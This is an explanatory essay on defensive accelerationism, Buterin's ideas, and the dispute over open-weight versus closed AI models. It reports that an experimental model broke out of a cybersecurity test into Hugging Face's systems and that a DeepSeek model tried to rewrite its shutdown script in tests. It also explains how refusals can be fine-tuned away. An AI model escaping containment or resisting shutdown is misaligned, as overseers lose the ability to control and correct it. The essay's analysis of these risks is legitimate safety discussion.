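# Defensive accelerationism and the dispute between AI openness and AI safety

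## The dispute over open AI models

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a proposal to speed up the technologies that protect people and spread power, instead of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Its supporters have offered it as common ground in a dispute about artificial intelligence that predates the essay. One side wants developers to publish their AI models for anyone to use. The other fears that publishing the most capable models, or building them too fast, could end in catastrophe.

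### What developers release

A finished AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Once a model is trained, copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

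Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, do not release the weights. Users reach the model through an app, a website or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can record what people ask, filter the answers, close criminals' accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Users can fine-tune these models, which means continuing their training on examples the users choose, without the developer seeing any of it.

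People often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than weights. It says anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose, and that outsiders can learn too little from the weights alone about how the developer made the model. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* therefore also require the training code, the data-preparation code, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Where the law forbids sharing, as with patients' records, a detailed description is enough. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute AI2, passed. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed because components were missing or the licences were too restrictive. Most models that companies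 publish, and nearly all the powerful ones that people argue about, are open-weight only.

Nobody can take back published weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it or upload it somewhere else. The developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version.

The safeguards are just as hard to maintain. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and fine-tune the refusals away. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users can "trivially" disable some of these protections, though they can still help against accidents and misuse by unskilled people. Developers can protect a model more durably by removing dangerous material from the training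 data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

### The case for release

People who favour open release usually argue first that it widens access. Few universities, small firms or poor countries can afford to develop a leading model, but they can download an open one and adapt it, for instance to a minority language or to drafting legal documents. They can also run it on their own machines, so that sensitive data never reaches another company's server.

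Researchers who have a model's weights can also study it in ways that a company's website does not allow, and having more people look makes it more likely that someone finds a flaw. Closed models can hinder legitimate security work. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes an episode from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff tried to investigate with commercial American models, but safety restrictions prevented the models from analysing some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model. This is a single case, and the same restrictions would also hinder an attacker.

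A more ordinary argument for open models is that they increase competition. More available models mean more suppliers and less of what the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* calls monoculture, in which everybody depends on the same few systems. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competition from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers can host and customise themselves.

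The last argument is about power. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as one benefit of open-weight models that they spread the capacity to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a handful of companies. He also doubts that restricting American developers would achieve much, since malicious people elsewhere could still get comparable models.

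Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in autumn 2023, concedes that malicious people can abuse open models. It argues that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

### The case for caution

The people who urge caution have two quite different fears about AI itself.

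Misuse is the harmful use of an AI system that works as its user wishes. The standard examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. A small number of experts can already do serious damage in these fields. The worry is that a capable model without safeguards would give many more people the same ability, including some with only moderate skills and very bad intentions. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, repeats a warning that future open releases are likely to help such people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. It adds that one serious incident could turn the public against open models altogether.

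Advocates of release respond that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a model of similar ability is already on the internet, one more changes little. This seems right for any single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in danger. Marginal risk is also hard to measure. A fair test of an open-weight model has to cover the most dangerous version that a determined person could make of it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for safety research, treats rigorously estimating that worst case as an unsolved problem.

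Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone meaning harm if an AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and is capable enough to resist correction. A company that runs a closed model can at least shut down its own servers, but once thousands of people have copies of an open-weight model, no single party can shut down every copy.

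In late November 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, reported tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters switched on. Editing a script in a test is not the same as escaping human control. But the difference between the two figures matters for open release, because people who download a model can run it without the filters. Keeping weights closed does not remove the risk either. The model that got into Hugging Face's systems belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed.

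### Concentrated power

The third fear is that a small group, whether a company or a government, will have sole control of very capable AI and use it to dominate everyone else. The AI may be perfectly obedient, which would help the group do this.

The fear of concentrated power makes the dispute hard to settle. The simplest protection against misuse is to restrict a model's weights to a few holders, which concentrates power. Publishing the weights spreads that power more widely but also gives criminals access to the model. Its effect on the risk of losing control of AI is less clear, since it creates copies that nobody can switch off but also lets many more researchers study how models go wrong.

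Both the openness and safety camps fear concentrated power. A person can want a dangerous model's weights kept private and still fear the company that holds them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights, in the same passage that discusses their risks.

As of December 2026, anyone who wants a powerful model that the big American companies do not control will probably end up with a Chinese one. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is some months behind the leading closed model (about three, by the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026)). The best American open-weight model is further back. It is uncertain how long Chinese developers will keep publishing their strongest work. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness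 but also for security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. On 3 December DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but introduced a separate approval for them, so clearance for its online service will not automatically allow a download.

### The autumn of 2023

When Buterin wrote, the argument was cruder, and much of it was about speed. On 16 October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a prominent venture capitalist, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology, and that it must now come from technology because population is levelling off and resources are limited. He thinks free markets are the best way to direct technology, and that the two together form a machine that makes everyone richer as long as nobody stops it. He considers AI the most important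 part of the machine because it can help with almost any problem, from car crashes to pandemics. He therefore concludes that slowing AI causes deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder".

The last step works only if AI itself is unlikely to kill many people, and the manifesto offers no argument for that. It lists "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival, among the slogans of what it calls a sixty-year campaign of "demoralization", next to "sustainability" and "tech ethics". Andreessen also lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture as enemies, so the fear of concentrated power appears in the manifesto too, though it does not mention open model weights.

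The manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints", and the first two are the pseudonymous Twitter accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Both belonged to founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible without deliberate steering. Beff Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, tries to derive the e/acc view from physics. It argues that life exists because the universe favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing energy and using it up, and that evolution, intelligence and capitalism are successive ways of getting better at this. It also argues that markets do well because they try many things at once, applying the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more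 its members differ in fitness. Regulators, on this account, reduce that variety and rely on simple models of a system too complicated for anyone to steer. The notes conclude that it is best to let the system adapt by itself, even if intelligence eventually leaves biological bodies behind.

This argument has two obvious gaps. First, people have no reason to want something just because the universe favours it. A reader illustrated this under the post with a story about a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because a decaying body feeds the ecosystem. Second, Fisher's theorem describes populations in which the less fit die out and the others survive, but the people the notes call "AGI alarmists" are worried about a mistake that nobody survives (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task). E/acc supporters also differ from advocates of open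 models. Both dislike central control, but the open-model advocates who signed the Mozilla statement warned of real risks and wanted scrutiny, while the e/acc notes treat worry as a brake on progress.

OpenAI had given its board the power to check the company's pursuit of profit if it became dangerous. In November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, refused to explain its reasons in any detail, and had to take him back after employees threatened to leave en masse. Much of the public discussion was about whether OpenAI was moving too fast towards superintelligent AI. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the phrase "effective accelerationism" also began to reach people outside Silicon Valley at this time.

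Buterin published *My techno-optimism* on 27 November. *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) reads it as a response to Andreessen. Buterin's essay shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology. Buterin thought OpenAI's attempt at a safeguard was well meant but ended up giving power to "an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people".

That month Buterin had also run polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather see a technology too dangerous to be free for everyone monopolised by one body or delayed by ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the delay, whichever of three monopolists Buterin offered. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls may well distrust central authority more than most, but the size of the majority surprised even Buterin, who was unhappy with the answer. Over the past century, better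 food, sanitation and medicine had lengthened lives so much that the two world wars appear only as dips in a chart of life expectancy, and on that record a ten-year delay would sacrifice a great deal. Disliking both options, Buterin turned to the question of which technologies to speed up.

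## What defensive accelerationism proposes

Buterin opens his essay with three versions of a popular internet drawing, in which a boy stands at a fork in a road, with one branch leading to a bright castle and the other to a dark one. In the anti-technology version, safety lies behind the boy and the only road ahead leads to the dark castle. In the accelerationist version, a bear chases the boy along a single road to the bright castle, so the faster he runs the better. Buterin's own version has both the bear and the fork. He explained in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the boy has to keep moving and also has to choose which road to take.

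Unlike Andreessen and the e/acc writers, Buterin does not trust markets to take technology in the right direction, and he cites two environmental examples. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. Both are good examples of deliberate steering, but only solar panels are an example of speeding up a technology. The Montreal Protocol worked mainly by phasing out the chemicals that destroyed ozone, and critics have asked ever since whether d/acc needs prohibitions too.

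### The four meanings of the "d"

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), published a little over a year after the first essay, defines defensive accelerationism most briefly, as building technologies that shift the balance from offence towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. The "d" stands for defensive, differential, decentralised and democratic.

Buterin puts defence first. He defines an attack as anything people do against others' interests that the others feel they have to react to. This includes hacking, fraud and invasion, and he extends the idea to natural threats such as viruses. Better defence means fewer people die and conflict destroys less wealth. It also gives people fewer reasons to control each other. Secure computers give governments less excuse to invade everyone's privacy while hunting for hackers, and fast vaccines remove the need to go after the people who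 spread a disease.

Buterin cares about this second benefit because of an experience with Gitcoin Grants, a programme that funds public-interest projects around Ethereum according to how many people donate to them and how much. In the fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin proposed that in the next round people could also pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are much worse at punishing than at rewarding, which is why even very democratic organisations often leave punishment to a central board. Defensive technology helps by leaving fewer decisions about punishment to make.

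"Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up. Buterin takes this idea from differential technology development, an older concept from effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He admits that sorting technologies this way is imprecise. For example, nuclear weapons favour attackers while nuclear power favours neither side, and a technology's role can change over time. He argues that "freedom" is also imprecise but still worth defending. That is a fair answer for most technologies, but general-purpose AI is hard to classify, since a model that finds flaws in software can help the person repairing it or the person breaking in.

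"Decentralised" rules out protection that depends on a single authority. Email shows how easily that dependence arises. Anyone can run an email server in principle, but spam made this so hard for small providers that a few large companies now handle most messages. Those companies protect users from spam, but they also control a basic means of communication.

"Democratic" is close to "decentralised" but adds that people should be able to decide things together. Buterin's example is pol.is, software that finds statements that otherwise hostile groups agree on. He concedes he is stretching the word "defence" to cover tools like this, and suggests calling them "democracy acceleration" instead.

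The four meanings of the "d" let Buterin present d/acc to different groups as a version of what they already believed. He describes it to e/acc supporters as a more selective kind of e/acc, and to effective altruists as differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He tells libertarians that it is a form of techno-libertarianism that accepts some government intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a Twitter account devoted to the danger of AI killing everyone had ever shared approvingly.

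### Easy defence and free government

Buterin claims that strong defences and dispersed power are linked. In his view, decentralised, democratic and liberal governments do best where defence is easy. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions and many people do not know who the president is. It survived among much larger neighbours partly through clever politics and partly because of its mountains. He adds Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples lived outside the control of states, according to the political scientist James C. Scott. His opposite case is the Eurasian steppes, which have no such barrier. Islands also do well, because they are easy for traders to reach but hard for armies. The mechanism is plausible,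 since a small community that can hold off a big neighbour does not have to submit to a protector.

Easy defence protects whoever owns the defences, so it favours freedom only if ordinary people own them. A medieval castle let a small garrison hold out against a much larger army, but most people were not free, because the castles belonged to lords who could defy the king and exploit the peasants outside the walls. Decentralisation is therefore a separate requirement, which good defences will not produce on their own. Buterin raises the case of castles himself, and says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of feudal lords.

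Free countries do not always need natural defences either. Denmark is flat, and Germany occupied it within a day in 1940, yet it is now one of the freest countries in the world, with allies to help protect it. Defensible geography may still favour freedom, as Buterin suggests, but a few hand-picked regions are not enough to establish how strongly.

### What goes wrong without each part

In the 2025 essay Buterin tests his definition by removing one element at a time, treating "decentralised" and "democratic" as a single element.

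Without its focus on defence, d/acc would be a decentralised version of e/acc, in which many people build powerful technology and nobody asks whether it mainly helps attackers. Buterin says plenty of people hold this view, including some who call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and more moderate enthusiasts for decentralised AI. He accepts that this approach may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group a person fears most. But as long as attacking is easier than defending, a catastrophe can happen at any time, or someone can offer protection and use it to take permanent control. The approach also does nothing about the possibility that AIs as a group become more powerful than humans as a group.

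Without decentralisation, people accept central control in exchange for safety. In the extreme case, which Buterin takes from a thought experiment, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. A much milder case is a biotechnology company that keeps its work closed to public scrutiny. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the centre, citing Covid as an example. Several governments funded gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous, and this may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash.

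The research funding is weak evidence because nobody has established where the virus came from. The mistake about airborne spread is stronger evidence because health authorities around the world relied on the same organisation's advice. But governments also paid for much of the vaccine development and manufacturing, so central institutions contributed to the defence too.

Without acceleration, d/acc becomes an attempt to slow technology or economic growth. Buterin objects to the harm delay would do, and he also thinks a slowdown would be unstable, because whoever found the most deniable way to keep advancing would get ahead unless a totalitarian government prevented it. He grants that restraint sometimes works, as it has so far with nuclear weapons, but says it cannot work forever.

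The nuclear case fits Buterin's argument less well than he acknowledges. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and only a handful of countries have built nuclear weapons in the half century since, which is a long time in any plan for AI. But non-proliferation relies on inspectors and pressure from great powers, so it is better evidence that slowing down can work than that it can work without central authority. Buterin allows for a temporary exception in the same essay, a soft pause that would cut the world's computing power at a critical moment for AI.

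### Four fields of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He then divides the first by size, into large and microscopic things, and the second by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is.

Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks its most underrated technology is infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation, so he wants tools that let people live comfortably without long supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion, though one company owns it, which is bad for decentralisation. He is much less keen on weapons, even for a cause he supports, because enthusiasm for them assumes that the strongest military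 power will reliably be on the right side in future wars.

Biological defence is the field where Buterin has done the most himself. He worries that someone can already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the finished material within five days. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, pays for ways to make infection harder and requires its projects to be open source. One of them is far-UVC, ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air and seems to do little harm to people in the room. It is attractive because it works without anyone's cooperation. Buterin compares it to the way nineteenth-century engineers defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply.

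In cyber defence, everyone agrees who the attacker is, as when someone empties another person's account. For this kind of defence, Buterin emphasises the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A person could use a digital passport to prove to a website that they are a citizen of some country and have not already registered, without revealing who they are. The website could then keep out spammers without collecting names or blocking entire countries.

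Information defence covers cases where people disagree about who is attacking, such as arguments over misinformation. Buterin's favourite tool for this is Community Notes, which lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm shows the notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, instead of those with the most votes. No official has to decide what is true, though the method presumably helps little when the two sides agree on nothing.

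Buterin imagines the fields working together in a story set in 2042. Within a day of a new virus appearing, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks. Someone with an immune condition has an AI assistant pick the safest restaurants using air readings from thousands of people's devices, and zero-knowledge proofs help keep those readings private. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, help people judge how seriously to take the news. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Because air filters have already cut transmission, this is enough to end the outbreak in two months. The story has no school closures or government orders, which d/acc wants to avoid.

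The 2025 essay also adds an axis to the scheme, running from "survive" to "thrive". Buterin felt that his first essay listed defences and hopes for the future without connecting them. He now argues that the same research often serves both. Solar panels and batteries help the economy grow, and they also keep a town running when the grid fails. Studies of how viruses persist in the body may explain Long Covid and perhaps also Alzheimer's disease. This overlap makes d/acc easier to fund, because customers will pay for cheap electricity even if they never think about disasters. Adding "thrive" also makes the definition looser, since almost any useful invention would count as helping people thrive.

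### A path for superintelligence

None of these defences settles what to do about superintelligent AI, which Buterin calls the elephant in the room. He sees AI as a new type of mind that could overtake humans as the most capable species, rather than as one more invention like the printing press. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at about 8 or 9%, down from 10% the year before.

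Buterin also worries about a friendly superintelligence. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live long, comfortable lives while AIs called Minds run everything. He thinks the humans in these books are basically pets. The world of Star Trek, where computers far more capable than people obey human officers, seems unstable to him because societies that let the machines decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control. He also thinks the machines might talk their way out of obedience, as an adult legally enslaved to an eight-year-old probably could.

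Buterin considers two common plans. One is for a single international organisation to build superintelligence. He doubts that people would trust anyone with that much power, because in seven of the nine results from his polls, respondents preferred delaying AI to letting one group monopolise it by at least two to one. The other is "polytheistic AI", in which many companies and people develop AIs so that none becomes dominant. He likes the aim, but a similar effort at Ethereum took deliberate work. The Ethereum network is safer if no single program runs most of it, and one program, Prysm, once had a share above 70%. Its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He expects AI to be harder to balance, since an AI that can improve itself may pull ahead before anyone reacts.

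Buterin's own proposal is to make AI less separate from people, beginning with AI as a tool. Most image generators in 2023 produced a picture from a single written instruction, but he prefers something like Photoshop, where the artist and the AI keep revising the picture together. In the 2025 essay he contrasts building "mecha suits for the human mind" with building self-sustaining new forms of intelligent life. The next stage would shorten the delay between person and machine, which could fall from seconds to milliseconds, using virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals and eventually brain-computer interfaces. The final result would be a superintelligence that closely combines machines and people, which he thinks might include uploading minds to computers.

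Buterin thinks this would give the AI less opportunity to pursue a plan that nobody wants, because people would give feedback at each step. It would also give developers something to build, whereas the safety movement has mainly told them to stop. He thinks some such step is unavoidable. Unless a world government can watch every small group with a few graphics chips, he argues, someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and people using tools with their hands will not be able to keep up.

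He concedes that brain-computer interfaces are dangerous because they could read from and write to people's minds. He also concedes that merging with machines is irreversible and might favour people who are already powerful. He would therefore like a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work instead of corporations. Wiblin suspects that merging with AI is a vain hope.

Competition threatens mere tools as much as it threatens Star Trek's arrangement, because a company whose AI waits for a person at every step will tend to lose to one whose AI does not. Buterin (2025) notes in *My response to AI 2027* that the length of the tasks AIs can complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months, so the industry was already moving away from the tools he recommends. Brain-computer interfaces would speed people up, but if people are still slower than the AI they are combined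 with, there will be pressure to leave them out. The path therefore works only if something holds autonomous AI back while the interfaces improve. Buterin does want superintelligence to come later, and says it would be less risky if it arrived in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

### Buterin's position on open-weight release

Buterin wants much of the defensive technology to be open source, including vaccines and medical devices. He is more careful about AI models. In his 2023 essay, he asks whether banning research on extremely advanced AI, and requiring developers to open-source whatever models remain legal, would be more popular than licensing a few companies. Under that arrangement, openness would reduce the profit motive and make access more equal, and the most dangerous models would not exist.

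Buterin was also willing to put safety requirements on some open models. SB-1047, a failed California bill, would have required developers to take safety-testing measures before releasing models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who called it a threat to open source, because the threshold covered only the most powerful models and probably left out even Meta's Llama 3. He objected instead that training cost would soon be a poor measure of how powerful a model was, since DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for $6 million.

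Buterin's most exact statement is his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which one AI gets far ahead of everybody else and, in the worse of two endings, kills everyone. He writes that an "open source bad" mentality "becomes more risky". Opponents of open weights often assume that defence is hopeless and that well-meaning developers must therefore reach superintelligence first. He replies that defence is hopeless mainly in worlds where one developer is far ahead, and that spreading technology helps to prevent such a lead. But he would "definitely not" call faster growth in frontier capabilities good "just because you're doing it open source".

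The two halves are consistent because a release can give more people an ability that someone already has, and it can also bring a new ability into the world. Publishing a model that is some months behind the leaders mostly spreads existing abilities, and Buterin's argument supports it. A company that trains and publishes the most capable model in existence does both. His argument is a reason to credit that company for sharing the model, but not for making it.

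By November 2026 Buterin had become more explicit about his sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. He expresses it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay disagreeing with Alexander about how safety-minded companies should behave, though he claims only "medium confidence" in everything he argues there. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he thinks wider access can serve defensive and political purposes when countries would otherwise depend on a few firms. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no organisation could easily control the full set. Publishing the weights would instead give everybody the full set, but either method could prevent a monopoly. The second EconoTimes report, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards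 Beyond One Company* (2026), describes his alternative as open access combined with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

Supporting d/acc is therefore not the same as supporting open release. Installing air filters in schools is d/acc, but it involves no AI model. Publishing a model that is mostly useful for designing pathogens spreads power but makes attacks easier, so it fails Buterin's first test. Supporting a release on d/acc grounds means showing that it both spreads power and helps defenders more than attackers. The hard cases are releases that would help criminals this year but weaken a monopoly in five years. Buterin's definition has no rule for weighing one effect against the other.

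## Related frameworks, and which of them need openness

Buterin wants both safety and widely distributed power, so he has to weigh one against the other. Most people with similar ideas mainly want safety, which makes open release an easier question for them. Some of their ideas predate d/acc, and others borrow from it. They disagree about whether developers should publish AI models, whether anyone has to slow down, and who gets to decide that a technology is defensive.

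### Changing the order of inventions

The "differential" in d/acc goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on tiny self-replicating robots could kill everyone. People can, however, influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommends "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, this would mean developing vaccines, drugs and sensors early and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

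Bostrom's differential technological development calls for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up beneficial ones, and d/acc mostly leaves out the slowing. Bostrom is also much more comfortable with central power than d/acc is. He counts surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, and he wants countries to be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a state that refuses to regulate something that could destroy the world. The "freedom tag" that Buterin uses to illustrate safety without decentralisation comes from a later paper of Bostrom's.

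Twenty years later, a group based mostly in Oxford tried to make the idea usable by governments and research funders. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, distinguish technologies that increase a risk from safety, defensive and substitute technologies, which reduce it. Sandberg, a member of the group, gives examples in *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as when engineers in the 1960s fitted nuclear weapons with locks that needed a code. A defensive technology protects people without changing the risky technology, as an airbag does. A substitute does the same job with less danger, like solar power in place of coal.

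The difference between safety and defensive technologies matters for open AI models. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safety technology, and anyone who has the weights can undo it. Repairing software that a criminal would attack is a defensive technology, and it works whichever model the criminal uses. So as developers publish more capable models, society has to rely more on defensive technologies.

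Sandbrink et al. have become more modest about the idea as a whole. The first version of their paper presents it as a principle, and a revision calls it "one lens" for thinking about policy. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the journal version, renames it. But their position on slowing down risky technologies became stronger. They first suggested that it may help to "delay" them, and later that it may help to "delay or halt" them.

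### Who judges what is defensive

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether the category of defensive technology is clear enough to be useful. When he raised hard cases, well-informed people often told him the technology was obviously defensive, while others told him it was obviously offensive.

One of his examples is a missile shield, which seems purely protective but could make a country less afraid to strike first, because it could shoot down the missiles fired in revenge. Its rival might also do something rash before the shield was ready. Another example is the brain-computer interface, which is central to Buterin's path to superintelligence but could also let companies and governments influence what people think. Bostrom's 2002 paper even recommends getting superintelligence early, because it would help with other risks. Nielsen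 suspects that few people today would call superintelligence a protective technology, though he has begun to find the argument plausible.

Nielsen accepts that existing technologies are often easy to classify. Fire-resistant building materials, for example, clearly reduce risk. But the concept is meant for judging the long-run effects of new technologies, which people are worst at predicting. Sandberg gives the example of Soviet military censors, who in the 1960s let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the work and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger lies in a technology's defining feature, as with a more transmissible virus, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. He expects it to work badly for general-purpose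 technologies, which suggests that AI models would be hard to classify this way.

Nielsen wants independent people with different outlooks to keep re-evaluating whether a line of work still reduces risk, instead of relying on a better definition. Sandberg adds a reason to want many judges for some decisions. A useful vaccine project needs only one funder who sees its value. But a dangerous invention also needs only one enthusiast, and the more people who can go ahead, the likelier it is that someone will do so by mistake. Having many independent decision-makers, as Buterin wants, therefore helps speed up defence but makes it harder to hold back dangerous inventions.

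Nielsen does think some research may have to be held back. In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. Defences might stop some of them, but if others beat every possible defence, the only protection is to avoid the research that leads to them. He still wants to speed up safety, and uses "coceleration" for accelerating safety and capabilities together. But he expects the market to supply only some of that safety. After three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets because their customers were the people at risk, but companies have much less reason to protect people who are not their customers.

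### The def/acc start-up programme

Matt Clifford is more optimistic about what companies will build. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies from scratch, and had advised the British government on setting up its AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced a London programme for founders of defensive technology companies. He writes that governments can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or people can "strengthen the shield" by building better defences, which he calls "close to a free lunch".

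Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. Entrepreneur First could then invest $125,000 for 8% of the company, plus another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Clifford suggested working on early pandemic detection, tools for governments to fight terrorists who have better cyberweapons, and ways of making a world with billions of AI agents go well. Microsoft gave a def/acc cohort cloud credits, which the companies could use to train AI models.

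Clifford's programme covers much of Buterin's list, including an extension of Community Notes, but leaves out most of his politics. Balvi requires open-source work, but Clifford's launch terms do not, and they would not stop a company from selling its product to a single government. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes def/acc as Bostrom's idea with more emphasis on speeding up defence than on slowing down offence. That seems right, and this emphasis makes the programme easy to promote because nobody has to give anything up.

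The investor also decides what counts as defensive. Clifford, who ran the programme personally, praises better missile defence and treats it as plainly good. Nielsen uses almost the same example to show how hard it is to decide what is defensive. However, a wrong guess by a small start-up fund does much less harm than one by a government.

### Adapting to models that people already have

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of the classification problem by starting from the harm. It divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates an AI capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two steps, for instance by making a model refuse requests or restricting who can have it. Adaptation acts on the later steps, on the assumption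 that the capability will spread.

The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details, which the paper calls avoidance. Defence makes the attempt fail, for example by training staff and letting very few people open the files. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal is in, for example by having planted false documents among the real ones. None of these measures requires knowing which model the criminal used.

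The argument for adaptation is based on the falling cost of training AI models. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth as much. A rule against models above a fixed level of ability would therefore cover more and more small developers, and perhaps one day private individuals.

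Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as good for openness. Without adaptation, they say, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict them. But they also advise AI companies to release their most advanced systems in stages, so that society has time to prepare. Adaptation makes open release safer but does not depend on it.

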